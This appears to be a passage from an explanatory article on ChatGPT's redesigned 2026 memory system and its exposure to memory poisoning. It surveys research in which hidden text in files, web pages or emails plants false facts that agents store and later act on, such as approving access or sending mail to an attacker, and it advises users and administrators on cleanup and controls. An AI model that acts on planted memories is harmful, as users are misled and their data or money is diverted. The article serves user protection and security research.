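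The background process works from many conversations and can pick up details the user mentioned only in passing. It also rewrites its stored notes. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went in July 2026. In an FAQ quoted by Thurrott, OpenAI gave contradictions as another reason for the change. The old list could contain both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", with nothing to reconcile them.

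According to OpenAI's current guide, memory can draw not only on chats but also on saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region.

The main difference for an attacker is that hidden text may no longer have to get the chat model to call the bio tool. A false claim could now enter memory if the background process finds it in a chat or file and treats it as a fact about the user. Whether this would work depends on how the process handles text the user did not write, which OpenAI has not explained.

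### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI measured in three ways how well ChatGPT used memory. It tested recall, for example whether ChatGPT recommended equipment that fit a camera the user had described. It tested whether ChatGPT followed preferences, such as by suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian. It also used questions whose correct answer changes with time, such as where to get takeaway after a trip has ended.

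The comparison covered saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025), and the new system (2026). Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for the last two:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

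ChatGPT improved most at staying current, by almost 23 percentage points, as expected from a process designed to revise old notes. Recall failures fell by nearly half, from 32.1 to 17.2 percent. ChatGPT still failed to follow preferences in more than a quarter of cases.

None of the three measures tested resistance to poisoning. They scored how well ChatGPT used what it remembered, without checking whether the memory was true. If a web page had planted the false claim that a user was vegetarian, a menu without meat would count as a success. Better scores could therefore mean that ChatGPT also follows planted preferences more reliably. Dash and colleagues found a similar conflict in other AI agents, where writing and retrieving memories more readily improved performance on long tasks but also gave attackers more opportunities.

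### The memory summary and Sources

Users can review the new profile in the memory summary, a Settings page that describes in ordinary prose the information ChatGPT has about them. They can type a correction into a text field or highlight a passage and correct it there. They can also add information and tell ChatGPT when to bring up a subject.

The page also has a "Don't mention this again" control, which makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes all the remembered information shown in the summary and turns memory off, but past chats remain, and ChatGPT can use them for memory again if the user turns it back on. OpenAI also advises users to delete single items from the summary, but its list of summary controls includes no button for this.

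The other main tool is Sources, which may appear below an answer when ChatGPT has used personal information. Since January 2026, Plus and Pro users had been able to see which past chats contributed to an answer. Sources can now also include saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the type of source, the user can open it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. Sources do not appear in shared conversations, so someone who receives a link cannot see whether memory shaped the answers.

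OpenAI acknowledges that both tools are incomplete. The summary is an overview that can leave out minor details, details OpenAI considers unsuitable for it, and details from sources that ChatGPT does not list individually. Sources may not show every factor behind an answer. A user who finds nothing suspicious in either tool therefore can't conclude that memory has not been poisoned.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that this makes memory harder to audit. Users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption ChatGPT made in the background can shape later answers without their noticing. The article exaggerates the contrast by describing the old list as something users wrote themselves, since Dash, Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created nearly all saved memories without being asked. But those memories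 were listed separately, so users could read each one and delete any that had been planted. In the summary, a planted claim might be half a sentence in a paragraph about shopping, or might not appear at all.

Some users would rather keep the list of saved memories. Deltarune objected to the change in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*. A reply described the two as serving different purposes, with saved memories under the user's control and the summary generated automatically.

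Where the option is available, users can return to the older system by selecting "Saved memories" in the memory settings. This restores the separate items, so it is a sensible choice for someone who often opens files from strangers and is willing to check the list. The list can still be poisoned, and switching does not delete the chat history. If a chat contains a false claim and the user later selects "Try improved memory", the background process may find it.

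### Deleting a false preference that came from a file

Suppose the user uploads the PDF brochure for kitchen equipment from the earlier example, and ChatGPT starts treating a particular shop as the one they prefer. The user notices a few weeks later, when ChatGPT recommends the shop for no clear reason. By then, the claim that they prefer it may be in five places. The table is based on OpenAI's guide.

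| Where the claim may be | What the user can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Correct the passage | The chat and file behind it |
| Saved memory | Delete the item | Mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Regular or archived chat | Delete the chat | A separate saved memory created from it |
| File in Library | Delete the file | Chats and memories that already contain the claim |
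| Connected app, if the PDF is also in Gmail or Google Drive | Delete the email or file there, or disconnect the app | Past chats that used content from the app |

OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It does not describe these logs as a source for answers, so they matter more for privacy than for poisoning. Deletions can also take time to reach every part of the system, so ChatGPT might repeat a claim shortly after the user deletes it.

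The order of these steps probably matters. If the user corrects the summary while the chat still exists, the background process could read the chat again and restore the claim. It is safer to delete the file and the chat first, then any saved memory, and correct the summary last. The claim could also return if the user later uses version history to restore the saved list from before the cleanup.

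Finding the right chat may be the hardest part. The user can ask for advice on buying kitchen equipment and check whether the brochure or its chat appears in Sources under the answer. If neither appears, they have to search their history for the name of the shop.

The claim may have spread to later chats too. If ChatGPT recommended the shop in three other conversations before the user noticed, the background process can also learn from those conversations to connect the user with the shop. *MemoryDojo* reported signs that planted content spread in all five memory systems it tested, none of which was ChatGPT's. OpenAI advises users to remove the information from any chats where it appears, which could mean deleting useful conversations because of one sentence.

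### Whether revision removes planted claims

Researchers have not published a test of poisoning against the memory system that OpenAI launched in June 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues ran the closest test, on the live ChatGPT website, but they published it in May, before the launch, and did not systematically test whether deleting, correcting or reviewing memories protects users. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported on a threat model from the security company Forcepoint that describes how hidden text on a web page can become a lasting "fact" for AI agents in general.

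Evidence from other systems gives some reason for optimism, because processing can weaken or filter out a planted claim before it does harm. *MemPoison* (2026) compared ways of storing memories and found that agents were most vulnerable when they kept the original text intact. Summarising the text into notes weakened the planted content somewhat, and breaking it into separate facts weakened it more. Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar effect when a separate memory manager selected what to keep. In attacks meant to change GPT-5.5's actions, and not only its answers, the manager stored the planted memory in 46.5 percent of attempts, compared with 91.5 percent when the chat model wrote its own memories.

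However, attackers can adapt to the memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, a system called Mem0 initially saved 60.75 percent of planted items to memory. The share rose to 77.42 percent after the researchers adjusted the items to suit how such systems work.

Summarising can also make a false claim look more reliable. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. When a conversation contained a tentative remark that someone called Alice had been promoted, both products always recorded as fact that she had administrator access. AI models that controlled access then approved requests based on the false record. A system that stored the original words kept the remark tentative.

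*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model that condenses a task into a short memory can drop the suspicious wording and any mention of the source but keep the part that triggers a harmful action. A user or filter that checks the memory afterwards then sees fewer signs of an attack than the original page contained.

Whether later revision corrects the mistake seems to depend on what information the system receives next. In another of Kwon's experiments, Alice really had been an administrator but had since lost those rights. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the memory, and the model wrongly approved none of 16 requests. Otherwise, both kept the outdated claim in all four test conversations, and the model wrongly approved 69 percent of requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. Kwon built these scenarios by hand and made the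 memory the only basis for the decision, so the percentages do not predict how ChatGPT would behave.

The pattern still suggests which planted claims ChatGPT's background process is likely to correct. A false claim that the user is vegetarian might not last long, because the user will eventually ask for a recipe with meat. The process can revise a memory of a trip after the trip's end date, without more information from the user. But a preference for a shop or lender has no end date, and users are unlikely to contradict a preference they don't know ChatGPT has recorded. The companies in Microsoft's study tried to plant this kind of commercial claim.

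The new system may be better protected against instructions meant to act in every conversation. The 2024 design put the whole list of saved memories into each new chat, which helped the SpAIware attack. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when doing so is likely to improve an answer. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a memory manager that selects memories in a similar way. It retrieved at least 90 percent of the planted memories meant to change how the assistant answered when the user's question was on a related subject, but no more than 8 percent when it was not. An instruction to leak every chat would therefore often go unused, while a planted preference for a shop would come up when the user wanted to buy something.

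Connected apps could add to the risk, because strangers can send a user email. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) describe an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address has changed. An assistant that remembers incoming mail stores the new address and later sends messages meant for the colleague to the attacker. Across five agent designs, the planted content entered memory in about 98 percent of attempts and was later used in about 60 percent. The researchers did not test ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not explain how much of a user's email its background process reads or remembers.

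### No single moment to confirm or undo

Rehberger's main proposals in 2024, like the "Memory updated" notice, depended on ChatGPT saving a memory at a particular moment. The background process may instead build a memory from several chats and revise it over weeks. It may be impossible to tell when a false preference entered the profile, so there is no obvious time to show a notice, ask for confirmation or offer an undo button.

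Pulipaka and colleagues point out a similar problem with systems that process memories after the conversation. Such a system has already taken in the hostile content by the time the processing runs, so a defence can't intervene during the chat. But later processing doesn't have to keep the user waiting, so OpenAI could use the extra time to compare a new claim with the rest of the user's history, or to check whether the claim came only from a file. OpenAI has not said whether it does either.

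OpenAI could restore some of the lost control by showing users a list of changes to the profile, with the chat or file behind each change and a way to reverse it. It already offers version history for saved memories on some plans, but its guide does not describe version history for the summary. A weekly list would interrupt people less than asking them about every memory. The list could start with claims that came only from files, web pages or emails, since these are the most likely to be planted.

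Sources shows that OpenAI keeps at least some record of where information came from, but the user still has to judge whether a source is trustworthy. The brochure might look harmless in the list because the user uploaded it.

Showing the source to the model is not enough either. In Kwon's tests, models mostly acted on a confident claim whether or not the text named a source. Labelling the memory "unverified" reduced wrong approvals from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a stricter method, in which software keeps the record of a memory's origin when a model condenses it. Before the agent acts, the software checks whether the memories behind the action come from a source with enough authority for the risk. Under such a rule, the agent might be allowed to use a memory from a brochure when listing shops but not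 when placing an order.

### Controls for organisations

Owners of Enterprise accounts have been able to turn memory off for their whole organisation since OpenAI added the feature to Enterprise in 2024. The new system has a separate permission, "Use improved memory", which administrators can give to everyone through the default role or only to people with certain custom roles. On personal accounts, a parent or guardian can manage some memory settings for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

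OpenAI turns improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise accounts with its Regulated Workspace option because its business associate agreement does not cover the feature. US health privacy law requires such an agreement when an outside company handles patient data. OpenAI therefore tells administrators to review who will get access and to warn those members not to enter protected health information.

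Having improved memory off by default also protects these organisations from attacks on the background process, although OpenAI does not present it that way. The default does not cover saved memories, which OpenAI treats as a separate system. If a hospital leaves improved memory off but allows saved memories, a malicious document could still poison an employee's list.

Companies without such legal duties could also use the permission for security. Recruiters and customer support staff open documents from strangers every day, so an administrator could withhold improved memory from them and allow it for colleagues who work mainly with internal files. The restriction would be broad, because OpenAI's guide describes no setting that keeps memory on while excluding uploaded files as a source.

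The guide also describes no way for administrators to search members' memories for a false claim. If the same malicious brochure reached 50 employees, the company would have to turn memory off for all of them or ask each one to check their summary, saved memories, chats, Library and connected apps.
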